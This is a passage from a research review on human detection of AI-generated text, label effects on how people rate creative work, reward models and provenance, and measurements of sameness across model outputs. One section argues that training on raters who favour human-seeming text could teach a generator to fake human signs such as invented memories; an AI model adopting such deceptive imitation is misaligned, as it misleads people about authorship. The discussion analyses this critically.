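The four readers who didn't write with chatbots did badly, as we would expect if people detect generated text by recognising a house style that newcomers haven't learned. They looked for blandness, but they tended to attribute any neutral tone to AI and so flagged a lot of ordinary journalism.

Some of the frequent users also had trouble detecting articles by unfamiliar models, as the house-style explanation predicts. Reader 2, who relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude, did worse on its articles, which tend to use different words. Reader 3 took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro uses both often. But three other readers who had never used Claude caught at least 97% of its articles, and four of the five caught at least 90% of the undisguised articles by o1-pro, which was new to all of them. So if these readers had learned a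 house style, models from at least two companies shared it.

The prose may have real flaws even if readers need experience to detect them, just as a corked wine is spoiled even if a novice doesn't notice. With exposure, readers might learn to recognise a harmless mannerism, or to notice a real weakness they used to overlook. Detection scores can't distinguish between these, because either would raise the scores.

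It also isn't certain that exposure made the difference. There were only nine readers, and the five good ones worked on writing, so they may have been more careful readers to begin with. Other kinds of expertise don't seem to be enough, though. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of research on whether people can recognise generated content, includes a study in which eight spine surgery faculty and fellows couldn't tell whether applicants' personal statements were AI-written. In another, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-generated academic texts and 64% of human ones, a *d′* of about 0.5. In *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026), four people with more than ten years of schooling in classical Chinese poetry each judged 600 poems, and did poorly enough that the paper calls the task "extremely difficult".

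*Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays* is one exception. It found that experts in both medicine and the humanities could identify ChatGPT's texts, largely by their style. The experts were comparing a generated text with a human-written one, which is easier than judging a single text.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that short training raised readers' accuracy on text from GPT-3, a much older model, only to about 55%. A better test would have people who don't use chatbots write with one for several weeks, and measure how well they identify generated text before and after.

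### Poems

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery ran the best-known experiment in which readers failed to tell generated poems from human ones. According to Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?*, they asked 1,634 people to read ten poems, five by a famous poet and five that ChatGPT-3.5 had written in that poet's style. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), an experiment on Czech poetry that also reviews earlier work, reports that the readers were right 46.6% of the time.

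Over more than 16,000 guesses, the readers' accuracy was too far below 50% to be bad luck. They must have noticed some difference between the two kinds of poem and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The poem they most often mistook for AI was T.S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript". Readers said that the human poems didn't make sense more often than they said this of the AI poems, and they apparently mistook difficulty for machine-made nonsense.

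The human and AI poems also differed clearly in form. *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) gives a simple rule that attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. The rule correctly classifies 88% of the human poems and 88% of the AI poems. Davis expects readers would have scored very high if they had first seen five labelled examples of each kind.

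Rhyming four-line stanzas are not a defect, and the rule's few mistakes include all five of the real Shakespeare sonnets. Readers can use these stanzas to recognize ChatGPT's poems only if they know that it writes this way almost regardless of which poet it is imitating. Experience of poetry doesn't teach them this, and participants with more experience did no better. Similarly, in *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates judged that humans had written 54% of the human poems and 52% of the poems by a model that had been through a poetry workshop.

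Porter and Machery also had 696 other people rate ten of the poems on qualities such as beauty and originality. Those who knew nothing about who wrote them gave ChatGPT's poems higher ratings on average. Davis thinks ChatGPT's poems are staggeringly banal but accepts Porter and Machery's explanation that casual readers prefer them because they are easier to understand. About 90% of the participants in the guessing experiment read poetry a few times a year at most.

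How much readers liked a poem may also have influenced their guesses about its source. Chen and colleagues, whose reanalysis of an online art test appeared earlier, report similar figures for ten poems, but they may be using Porter and Machery's data, so their results may not be independent confirmation. Readers rated the AI poems 5.30 out of 7 and the human ones 4.18, and judged 61% of the AI poems and 55% of the human ones to be human. For each extra point a reader gave a poem, the chance that they called it human was about 11.7 percentage points higher.

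At that rate, the AI poems' advantage of 1.12 points should have made readers call them human about 13 percentage points more often than the human poems. The actual difference was 6 percentage points. So if readers had liked both kinds of poem equally, they might have told them apart slightly better than chance. This rough calculation assumes that liking a poem led readers to guess that a human wrote it.

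### Conversations

In a Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a person exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and decides which is the human. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports on 1,023 such games of up to five minutes, played with students and online workers. Some models received only basic instructions and useful background, while others were also told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

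With the persona, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed for the human in 73% of its games, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in 56%. Without it, they passed in 36% and 38%. GPT-4o, which the researchers tested only without the persona, passed in 21%. The persona made this difference for GPT-4.5 with no change in the model's training. People had identified GPT-4.5 mostly by its default manner, and it can write in another manner if somebody describes one. Bergen similarly says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human-like but are less able to work out what that would take.

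The 27% result is again far below chance, so people noticed a difference between the two partners but misread it. Jones and Bergen suggest that people compare each partner with their own idea of how humans and machines behave. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, passed for human in 23% of its games, about as often as GPT-4o. Some people chose it because it was unlike the AI they knew, and one wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude."

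Longer conversations didn't help judges identify the models. In a later experiment, 205 people played 396 games of 15 minutes each, and GPT-5 with the persona passed for human in 59% of its games. LLaMa-3.1 passed in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), Finnish judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The researchers had expected the Finnish language and culture to make the model easier to identify. With so few games, though, the judges' true accuracy could be well above or below 50%.

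People who only read a conversation may be worse at telling humans from AI than those who take part. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) asked 109 students to read transcripts of earlier Turing tests and judge whether the one partner in each was a human or an AI. The students were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the people who had asked the questions. The questioners came from a different population, so this isn't a clean comparison. The students improved as they read more transcripts, even though nobody told them the answers.

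Jones and Bergen found that people who often used chatbots were no better at the test, which seems to contradict the experiment with news articles. But some of the four readers who failed in that experiment also used language models, though not for writing. People may learn more about a chatbot's prose by editing its drafts than by asking it questions. The persona would also have hidden many of the habits that frequent users know.

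### Why the results differ

| Study | Readers | What they judged | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | 5 who write with AI | News and magazine articles, GPT-4o | 95% |
| Russell and colleagues | 4 who don't | The same articles | 52% |
| Porter and Machery | 1,634 non-experts | Poems, ChatGPT-3.5 | 47% |
| *Creating a digital poet* | 50 humanities students and graduates | Poems, workshop-trained model | 51% |
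| Jones and Bergen | Students and online workers | Five-minute chats, GPT-4.5 without persona | 64% |
| Jones and Bergen | The same groups | Five-minute chats, GPT-4.5 with persona | 27% |
| Jones and Bergen | Online workers | 15-minute chats, GPT-5 with persona | 41% |

These results don't conflict, because the experiments differ in almost every way. Two of the differences have clear effects, since each shows up within a single study. Accuracy varied among readers of the same articles and with the prompt given to the same model.

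The effects of length and genre are harder to judge, because none of these experiments varied one and kept the rest fixed. Chat messages in the Turing tests were limited to 300 characters, which leaves much less room than an article does for tidy endings or lists of three. But Rathi and colleagues found that accuracy was lower on longer transcripts. They attribute this to the original questioners being able to stop as soon as they were sure, so the short conversations tended to be the revealing ones. A strange phrase that looks like a mistake in a news article may be deliberate in a poem.

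Results also depend on how the question is asked. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans*, people sorted texts into five categories, from purely human to purely AI, with mixtures in between. They were right 19% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Sometimes they confused neighbouring categories, which a yes-or-no question would not have counted as an error.

Research from 2026 has mostly tested ordinary readers, often with models that were no longer new. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts written by people or by one of six models, including GPT-4o, and found no reliable difference in how human the two kinds of text seemed. Readers who knew more about the subject were more accurate. The paper's figures are hard to reconcile, because it also reports that 1,054 participants judged at least five texts each, which would make more than 5,000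 judgements.

No one seems to have repeated the experiment by Russell and colleagues with the models of late 2026, so we don't know whether frequent users would still do so well. AI models can still find traces of authorship in new text, though human readers may not notice them. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on 200 stories, half of them in the two models' own prose and all of them newer than the models' training data. The models identified the authorship of these stories about as well as that of the study's older fiction.

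### Disliking the prose

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) measured preference instead of detection. It asked 28 readers trained in a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) writing programme and 516 other college-educated readers to choose between excerpts by expert human writers and by AI.

When the AI was given only a prompt, and had not been fine-tuned on an author's books, MFA readers preferred the human excerpts for writing quality by odds of about eight to one. General readers leaned towards the AI excerpts, by odds of 1.8 to one. The MFA readers may have learned to notice real weaknesses in the AI's prose, or they may have absorbed the taste of their programmes.

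The two groups also differed in how far their members agreed with one another. The usual measure is kappa, which compares the observed rate of agreement *p*ₒ with the rate *p*ₑ that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Agreement on writing quality, measured by kappa, was 0.41 among the MFA readers and 0.08 among the general readers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. The MFA readers partly shared a standard for quality, while the general readers shared almost none.

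People who dislike machine prose often call it "slop". Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 specialists in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy what they meant by it. From their answers the researchers derived seven kinds of fault:

- **Usefulness of the information:** too little content for the length, and irrelevance.
- **Quality of the information:** factual errors, and bias.
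- **Style:** repetitive or formulaic structure, incoherence, and unsuitable tone, which includes wordiness and needlessly complex vocabulary.

Three professional copy-editors then read news articles from Russell and colleagues' collection, along with short answers to search queries. They decided whether each text as a whole was slop, then highlighted the faulty passages. They called about a third of the texts slop but agreed poorly on which ones, with kappa values of −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 for the three pairs of editors. Shaib and colleagues attribute the low values partly to the rarity of slop, but about a third is not very rare, and agreement was also poor on a measure that corrects for rarity.

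The editors agreed much more about where the faults were than about whether those faults spoiled the text. When one editor highlighted a passage, another had highlighted an overlapping one 64% to 80% of the time, depending on the pair. This is a problem for training a model to avoid slop, because a yes-or-no label on a whole text would preserve the editors' disagreement and lose the locations of the faults.

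All seven faults made editors more likely to label a text slop. Irrelevance was the strongest predictor, followed by thin content and unsuitable tone. Factual errors and bad structure mattered most in the short answers, so at least some of what the editors disliked was plain error. In the news articles, style and relevance mattered more. But the same editors highlighted the faults and judged the texts, so an editor who had already called a text slop may have looked harder for faults.

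Shaib and colleagues also tried to predict the label automatically. Measures of syntax, such as how deeply clauses are nested, worked better than measures of vocabulary. Given one text that the editors called slop and one that they didn't, the best syntax-based method would rank them correctly about 68% of the time. The researchers suggest that readers may react to sentence patterns they can't consciously identify. That would help explain why people find prose lifeless without knowing why, but 68% is a modest score, with a margin of error of about nine points.

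Given the same guide as the editors, GPT-5 labelled only 8% of the texts as slop. Its agreement with the editors was close to zero, but this means little by itself, because the editors hardly agreed with one another. Still, it missed almost nine in ten of the texts the editors labelled as slop, so a developer who used it to screen a model's writing would let most of the slop through.

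## Experiments that change only what people believe about the source

In most of the experiments described so far, people had to guess who or what made a work. In others, researchers tell them, sometimes falsely. If people like the same story less when told that an AI wrote it, the text can't be what caused the drop.

### How a label experiment works

In *Where does the bias begin?*, 65 participants saw pairs of paintings, one labelled as human-created and the other as AI-generated, and rated how much they liked each. An AI had made all of them. The researchers swapped the labels for half the participants so that each painting appeared equally often under each label, and an especially pretty painting would raise the ratings for both labels equally.

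Let *R*(*s*, *ℓ*) be the average rating of works whose true source is *s* and whose label is *ℓ*. Two different effects can then change a rating:

$$\text{label effect}=R(s,\text{human})-R(s,\text{AI}),\qquad \text{source effect}=R(\text{human},\ell)-R(\text{AI},\ell)$$

Most researchers use only human works or only AI works, so they can measure the effect of the label but not the effect of the actual source, as *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes. To compare the two effects, they need both kinds of work, each labeled correctly for some people and incorrectly for others.

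Earlier label studies mostly used pictures. *Defending humankind*, for example, reports four experiments with 1,708 people, who liked the same artwork less when it was labeled as AI-made. They also found it less creative and felt less awe.

### The same stories under different labels

In *Art-ificial Intelligence*, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023) initially reported that disclosing the use of AI had no meaningful effect on how people rated creative writing. But by June 2024, they had run 16 experiments with 27,491 participants and found that readers rated the same writing 6.2% lower on average if they believed an AI had helped write it, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

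*The authenticity penalty*, a trade-press summary, reports an effect size of 0.24 (Cohen's *d*), which is the gap between the two average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. At 0.24, a randomly chosen reader who saw the human label will give a higher rating than one who saw the AI label about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. The effect is small, but the AI label lowered ratings by a statistically significant amount in 14 of the 16 experiments.

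The researchers tried and failed to shrink the penalty. They gave the AI a name and a backstory, had people read about AI's emotional abilities, and described the AI as a human writer's tool. They also used prize-winning stories by human authors, in case readers were reacting to weak writing by ChatGPT. Ratings fell by about 0.39 points whether stories were credited to an AI or to a person working with one.

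In one experiment, 3,590 readers also rated how eerie they found a story. Labeling the story as AI-written raised eeriness ratings (*d* ≈ 0.4), although they stayed low. So some of the eeriness people report may come from believing that AI wrote the text, even when the text has no strange features. In another experiment, the label lowered ratings of the writing but made no clear difference to whether readers would give up a ten-cent bonus to read another piece.

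Raj and his colleagues think the label lowers ratings by making a story seem less authentic. In the eight experiments that measured authenticity, the label lowered ratings by 0.327 points. Their statistical analysis attributed 0.292 of those points to authenticity, leaving a direct effect of only 0.034. But readers may call a story authentic because they like it, and "authentic" may partly mean "written by a person", in which case the result is close to circular. Other measures could also account for the label's effect. In three experiments, adjusting for how much effort readers thought the author had made turned the effect positive.

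Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable penalty for the AI label. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two summery stories of about 200 words, and told readers that the author was human, that it was Claude, or nothing about the author. Across the 254 readers in the analysis, average ratings on a seven-point scale were 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label.

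This result is consistent with the larger series. The gap between the two labels gives a *d* of about 0.14, with a margin of error of about 0.3, so the true effect could be zero or the 0.24 found in the larger series. An experiment needs about 270 readers per label to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.24, and this one had about 80 per label.

Of the three groups, the unlabelled stories did worst on average. If that held up in a larger sample, it would mean that readers reward human authorship rather than punish AI authorship. Experiments that compare only a human label with an AI label can't distinguish between these two effects.

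The label did change how long readers thought a story had taken to write, with a typical estimate of 148 minutes for stories labelled as human-written and 6 minutes for those labelled as AI-written. Readers who gave longer estimates tended to enjoy the story more, even among those who knew that an AI had written it. Readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend a story labelled as AI-written, but readers who liked AI were not. An average effect near zero can therefore hide a penalty among some readers.

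### Swapping the labels

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, varied the label and used texts from both sources. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a French book of 1947 that retells one dull anecdote about a bus ride in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Participants saw the two versions side by side and chose the one that better matched the named style, such as Cockney or a sonnet. One group saw no labels, another saw true labels, and a third saw the labels swapped. The researchers put the same choices to 13 AI models. The table gives the share of choices that went to GPT-4's version:

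| Labels | 556 people | 13 AI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Averaging the true and swapped conditions cancels out the effect of the labels. On that average, about 54.7% of people chose GPT-4's version, close to the 55.3% who chose it with no labels. The labels moved the result by nearly 7 points in either direction, enough to hide a slight preference for the machine's writing. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2025) likewise found that readers favoured text labelled as human even when the labels were false.

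However, the human label also named Queneau and his translator, so some people may have deferred to a published author. Haverals and Martin tried other wordings only on the AI models.

Those models were two and a half times as sensitive to the label as people were. Developers who use an AI model to judge writing therefore shouldn't tell it where the writing came from. The models presumably learned this bias from human writing, since they have no stake in who gets the credit.

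Swapping the true labels multiplied people's odds of choosing GPT-4's version by 1.75. The readers with MFA training described earlier saw no labels, yet favoured human excerpts for writing quality by odds of about eight to one. The tasks differ, and those readers may have guessed which excerpts were AI-written. But for such guesses alone to explain their preference, beliefs about the source would have to affect them far more strongly than they affected Haverals and Martin's participants.

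### Pictures, music and video

de Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, combined the results of many label experiments on pictures. The AI label had a moderate negative effect on judgements of meaning and skill, such as how profound a picture was. It had a small negative effect on feelings such as liking and awe, and another small one on how people perceived basic features such as colour. The last result rests on only six studies.

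The effects varied widely between studies. They were weaker among younger people, and Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep*, reports that they were stronger online than in laboratories and galleries. De Rooij told Dolan that many experimenters present AI as an independent artist, which may provoke a stronger reaction than AI does in practice, where artists mostly use it as a material.

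*Human creativity versus artificial intelligence* shows how large the effect can look in a small sample. Its 92 participants rated the same artworks an average of 5.12 if they believed people had made them and 4.47 if they believed an AI had, a *d* of about 0.7. The label clearly changed how sincere and moving they found the works, but had only a marginal effect on how beautiful they found them.

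Expectations about the medium also seem to matter. The review *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* describes an experiment in which listeners liked classical excerpts less when they thought an AI had composed them. With electronic music, this belief made no consistent difference, perhaps because listeners already expect machines to play a large part in it.

The effect can also depend on what else people expect to see. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* describes an experiment in which people trusted supposedly AI-written Airbnb host profiles less, but only if they thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Most people who browse the internet today expect such a mix.

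No one seems to have run the equivalent experiment on video, showing the same clip to two groups and telling only one that it was AI-generated. The closest evidence is the link between gaze and verdicts in the earlier study by Shi and colleagues, who suggest that viewers start searching for anomalies as soon as they know a video could be fake. But the viewers in that study formed their own beliefs, so something in the clips may have caused both the belief and the gaze.

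### Doubting real footage

Suspicion can spread to videos that have no label. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) at the MIT Media Lab divided 100 people into two groups. One group watched realistic, clearly disclosed AI-generated videos, and the other watched human-made videos. Both groups then watched human-made videos. The people who had seen the AI videos reported more doubt about the later videos' authenticity, less confidence in their own judgement and less social connection.

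Every video in the second half was human-made, so the experiment can't show whether people became worse at telling real from fake or just became more likely to answer "fake". Answering "fake" more often could be sensible. Someone who can't tell the two apart and thinks one clip in ten is generated should give any clip a 10% chance of being fake. If they learn that half of all clips are generated, they should raise that to 50%, even for a genuine recording.

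It is also unclear what caused the doubt. The control group had less reason to think about AI, so a written reminder that fakes exist might have raised as much doubt as the videos did. A third group that read such a reminder but saw no AI videos would help settle this. The experiment was also small, and a larger one may well find weaker effects. Still, it suggests that a change in the viewer can make a flawless real video seem artificial.

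### Whether a perfect forgery lacks anything

In *Languages of Art* (1968), Nelson Goodman imagined a Rembrandt beside a copy so good that he couldn't tell them apart by looking. He argued that their different histories still matter aesthetically, because knowing that one is a copy gives him a reason to look for differences he may learn to see later, and changes how he looks at them now.

Nelson Goodman's best example was Han van Meegeren, who sold his own paintings as Vermeers and fooled experts. Once people had a set of known van Meegerens to compare, even amateurs could see that they didn't look like Vermeers. Readers who have edited enough of ChatGPT's drafts may learn to recognize its writing in much the same way. On this view, a label is useful because people can use it to group examples that belong together.

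But Goodman's argument depends on a difference that somebody might eventually find. He accepted that literature works differently. Any correctly spelled copy of a poem is a genuine instance of it, so nobody can forge an existing poem as they might forge a painting, and they can only lie about who wrote it. In the label experiments on stories, the readers all had the same words, so there was no difference to find.

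In his 1979 essay "Artistic Crimes", Denis Dutton argued that every work of art is partly a performance, in which somebody overcame difficulties with the means available. A listener who admires a pianist's speed will feel cheated on learning that an engineer sped up the recording, even though it sounds the same as before. Dutton thought that a forger likewise misrepresents what somebody achieved.

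Alfred Lessing had objected to this kind of view in 1965. He thought that a forgery could be just as beautiful as an original, but that it lacked originality, which belongs to the history of art and not to how a picture looks. Dutton and Lessing agree that a forgery lacks something, but disagree about whether that is an aesthetic fault. Their disagreement matters less here, because on either view what is missing is not a visible feature of the painting.

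Newman and Bloom (2012), in *Art and authenticity*, tested whether ordinary people think like Dutton. In five experiments they described an original object and a duplicate, and varied both the kind of object and how each came to exist. People valued original artworks more because they saw them as the product of a unique creative act, which is close to Dutton's idea, and because the artist had physically touched them, as if the works had taken on some quality of the artist.

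Physical contact can't explain a penalty for AI-written stories, since someone reading a human author's words on a screen isn't touching anything the author touched, but the author's creative performance might. *The Mind in the Object* proposes a third explanation, that people value certain objects as the expression of a human mind. Its experiments separately varied whether an object was made by hand or by machine and whether its symbolic content came from a person or from software. The mechanism applied to symbolic objects but not to functional or merely decorative ones, and creative performance couldn't account for it.

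The duplicates in these experiments were mostly imaginary, and people may not behave as they say they would. Newman himself warns, in Pacific Standard's *Why Original Artworks Move Us More Than Reproductions*, that such results are about how people think about the value of originals, not what makes them valuable. A belief about art could be both widespread and silly. However, *The Vanity of Small Differences* argues that a preference for things the artist touched isn't clearly irrational, even if it is rooted in magical thinking.

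### Prejudice or an interest in provenance

A label penalty is easiest to call prejudice when people are judging a quality that doesn't depend on the source. Haverals and Martin asked which passage was better Cockney, and that doesn't depend on whether Queneau wrote it. People who find a picture's colours less vivid after reading that an AI made it are also mistaken about the picture.

Other judgements are about the source. Readers who thought Claude had spent six minutes on a story were much closer to the truth than those who thought a person had spent two and a half hours on it. If they cared about how much work went into the story, they had good reason to be less impressed. The same goes for skill and sincerity. De Rooij found the largest effects on judgements of meaning and skill, which fits this explanation, although prejudice could produce the same pattern.

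People may also use the source as evidence of quality. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that AI labels made people think content was less accurate. That would be a reasonable guess for someone who can't check the facts and knows that language models sometimes invent them, but prejudice if the person had checked the facts and still rated the text lower.

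If readers use the label only as evidence about the work, the penalty should disappear when they can fully assess the work themselves, but if they care about provenance, it should survive even when they are certain that two works are identical. Newman and Bloom's scenarios come close to that certainty by stipulating that the duplicate is perfect, and people still preferred the original. Nobody seems to have run a similar test with AI labels by showing people two identical poems, telling them that a person wrote one and an AI happened to produce the other, and asking which they would rather have.

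Many people also misjudge who made a work when it has no label. In their study of the online art test, Chen and colleagues found that between a third and two fifths of people in every group chose an AI-made favourite that they believed a human had made. This included the people most hostile to AI art, who may have cared sincerely about human authorship. In the study's data on poems, the gap in ratings between poems that readers believed were human-written and those they believed were AI-written was about as large as the effect of telling readers who the author was.

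### Why training on outputs can't supply provenance

Suppose that the value of a work to somebody has two parts, one that depends on the output *y* and one that depends on its history *h*:

$$v(y,h)=a(y)+b(h)$$

If a person and an AI write identical poems, *a* is the same for both, but *b* may differ. A reward model receives only the prompt and the output, so it must give both poems the same score, however large and accurate it is and however many people helped to train it.

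Preference data doesn't even record the missing part. When a rater compares two outputs from the same generator, both have the same history, and the gap between their values is

$$v(y_w,h)-v(y_l,h)=a(y_w)-a(y_l)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only this gap, so *b* cancels out. A rater who deeply dislikes all machine-made poetry could therefore make the same choices as one who doesn't mind it.

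The two parts may not simply add together. People may care a great deal about who wrote a love letter and very little about who wrote a weather report. A rater who knows that an AI wrote both of two texts might then prefer the one where human authorship matters less. Training could steer the generator toward texts of that kind, but it couldn't give a generated love letter a human author.

Training could do more harm if raters don't know the source and some of the texts are by people. Raters might favour whatever seems human, and the generator would then learn to imitate signs of a human author, such as a childhood memory or a small confession. Its score would rise, but it would only have become a better forger, in Dutton's terms, and more able to deceive people who wanted a human author.

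Poor taste in a reward model is a different problem. The model may score a tidy, predictable ending above a surprising one, but the two endings differ in their words, so better raters or better data could teach it to favor the other. Changing the words can't satisfy someone who cares how the work was made. They need a reliable record of its origin, and if they wanted a person to have made it, the record of a generated work will disappoint them.

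## Measurements of sameness across large numbers of outputs

Anyone with enough of a model's poems can measure how much they resemble one another, even though a reader can't tell from a poem's words how it was written. Researchers usually collect these outputs by sending a model the same prompt many times. Every common method of scoring their resemblance misses something.

### How to score resemblance

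The most popular method uses an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score for two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, *u* and *v*:

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Identical texts score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. But the score mixes topic, format, wording and ideas, so two sensible answers to one question will score well above zero even if they disagree. It can also change very little when the style changes. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that when three language models polished 2,000 Reddit posts and scientific preprints, 87% of the scores between an original and its rewrite were above 0.95. These scores would hardly have shown it if all 2,000 texts had been rewritten in the same voice.

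Counting distinct answers comes closer to what people mean by sameness. A person or another language model labels the idea in each output, and the analyst computes an effective number of ideas from their shares *p*:

$$N=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Ten equally common ideas give an *N* of 10. If one idea takes up 90% of the outputs and ten others share the rest equally, *N* is about 1.7, so a value near 2 doesn't mean there were only two ideas. The count also depends on the labeller, who might treat "time is a river" and "time is a tide" as one idea or two.

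Word counts need less judgement, and they detect habits that hardly affect meaning. But variety within a text is different from variety across texts, because a model can fill one page with unusual words and then use the same words on the next. In one group of texts in *Human vs. LLM Creativity*, language models' texts scored 191 and people's scored 97 on a measure of how long a text continues before its vocabulary becomes repetitive. Yet *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that people draw on a larger stock of words and phrases across a whole collection than models do.

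All these scores need a human baseline, because people repeat one another too. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) measures the difference between a model's text and a person's relative to how much two consecutive passages of human text normally differ.

### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known measurements of sameness have no such baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 26,070 real chatbot requests that had no single right answer. It put 100 of these to more than 70 language models, which each answered every request 50 times at settings that allow a good deal of randomness. People also rated some of the answers, to test reward models.

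In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs of models. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself" when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 also shared phrases in their advertisements for a phone case, which is more surprising because the two models come from different companies.

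The paper's main illustration is the request "Write a metaphor about time". When Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 answers from 25 models, most clustered around "time is a river", with a smaller cluster around "time is a weaver".

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) re-examined these results. Jiang and colleagues had used the similarity of answers to unrelated requests as a reference point. Schaeffer and colleagues measured how similar two answers to the same request are when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They sorted answers from 43 of the original models by idea and compared answers across ideas. The table shows their results beside the original ones.

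| Answers compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Different requests | Median about 0.11 |
| Same request, different ideas | Median 0.70–0.72 |
| Same request, different models | Average 0.71–0.82 |
| Same request, same model | Average above 0.8 in 79% of cases |

Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request. The least similar pairs of models score about the same as answers with different ideas. The exact amount is unknown without human answers for comparison, because the models may share a style that raises the scores of even their different ideas. Some convergence remains. Jiang and colleagues report that 61% of pairs from the same model scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, compared with 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas. This comparison is rough because the 61% seems to come from averages for whole requests, not individual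 pairs.

The time metaphors had one dominant idea and many rare alternatives, which differs from the original description. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90% of the answers from the original 43 models and in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 other models, most of them newer. Weaving appeared in only 3% of the original answers. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

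None of this shows that the models repeat themselves more than people do. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a base model that imitated people perfectly would make the comparison as often as people do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out how often that is by paying people online to answer three of the prompts, but they did not use the replies because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

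Comparisons of AI and human writing disagree about which is more varied. According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), Moon, Green and Kushlev found in 2024 that each human essay added about two to eight times as much to the variety of a collection as an essay by GPT-4. But in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), AI-written fiction was on average more varied within a genre than human fiction. Giving the model a different author's biography for each text reduced the similarity between texts from 0.68 to 0.58, so some of that variety came from the prompts. Measurements of sameness therefore depend on the prompts as well as the model.

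### Vocabulary and grammar

In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues took 12,000 English texts, from academic papers to television scripts, and cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They had six language models continue the first passage in the same style, then compared each continuation with the second passage as a human baseline.

GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as the human writers, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring." It used nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, 2.1 times as often. It used "tapestry" 155 times as often, and the word appeared in 23% of its passages. Meta's Llama 3 base models were much closer to the human rates than the post-trained versions were.

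These habits were regular enough for a program to distinguish human text from a particular model's text using 66 features of vocabulary and grammar, usually with 93% to 98% accuracy. Accuracy fell considerably on scientific abstracts by an older model, so the differences depend partly on the model and the genre. All six models date from 2024, and current ones may have different habits.

Some of these habits are out of place in certain genres, though none is an error. Reinhart and colleagues point out that words such as "tapestry" would be unremarkable in a novel but look odd in a newspaper or an academic paper. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, similarly found that ChatGPT's writing varied less between kinds of text than human writing did. A reader who knows a genre well might notice a misplaced word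 without having seen any generated text before. Readers may therefore not need to learn a house style first, although knowing the genre didn't help the four readers of news articles described earlier who never wrote with chatbots.

The same sort of vocabulary has spread through published science. In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) counted words in 14.4 million biomedical abstracts. They used each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict its frequency in 2024, then looked for words that appeared more often than predicted. "Delves" was 28 times as common as predicted. Nearly all the excess words during the Covid pandemic were about subject matter, such as "respiratory". In 2024 nearly all of them concerned style, and two thirds of those style words were verbs.

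Such an excess gives a minimum for how many abstracts a language model had helped to write. Kobak and colleagues put it at about 10% for 2024. In August 2026, three of the same group's researchers explained why this was far too low. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, start from the share of texts containing a marker word, *q*. If a share β of authors had help from a model, then

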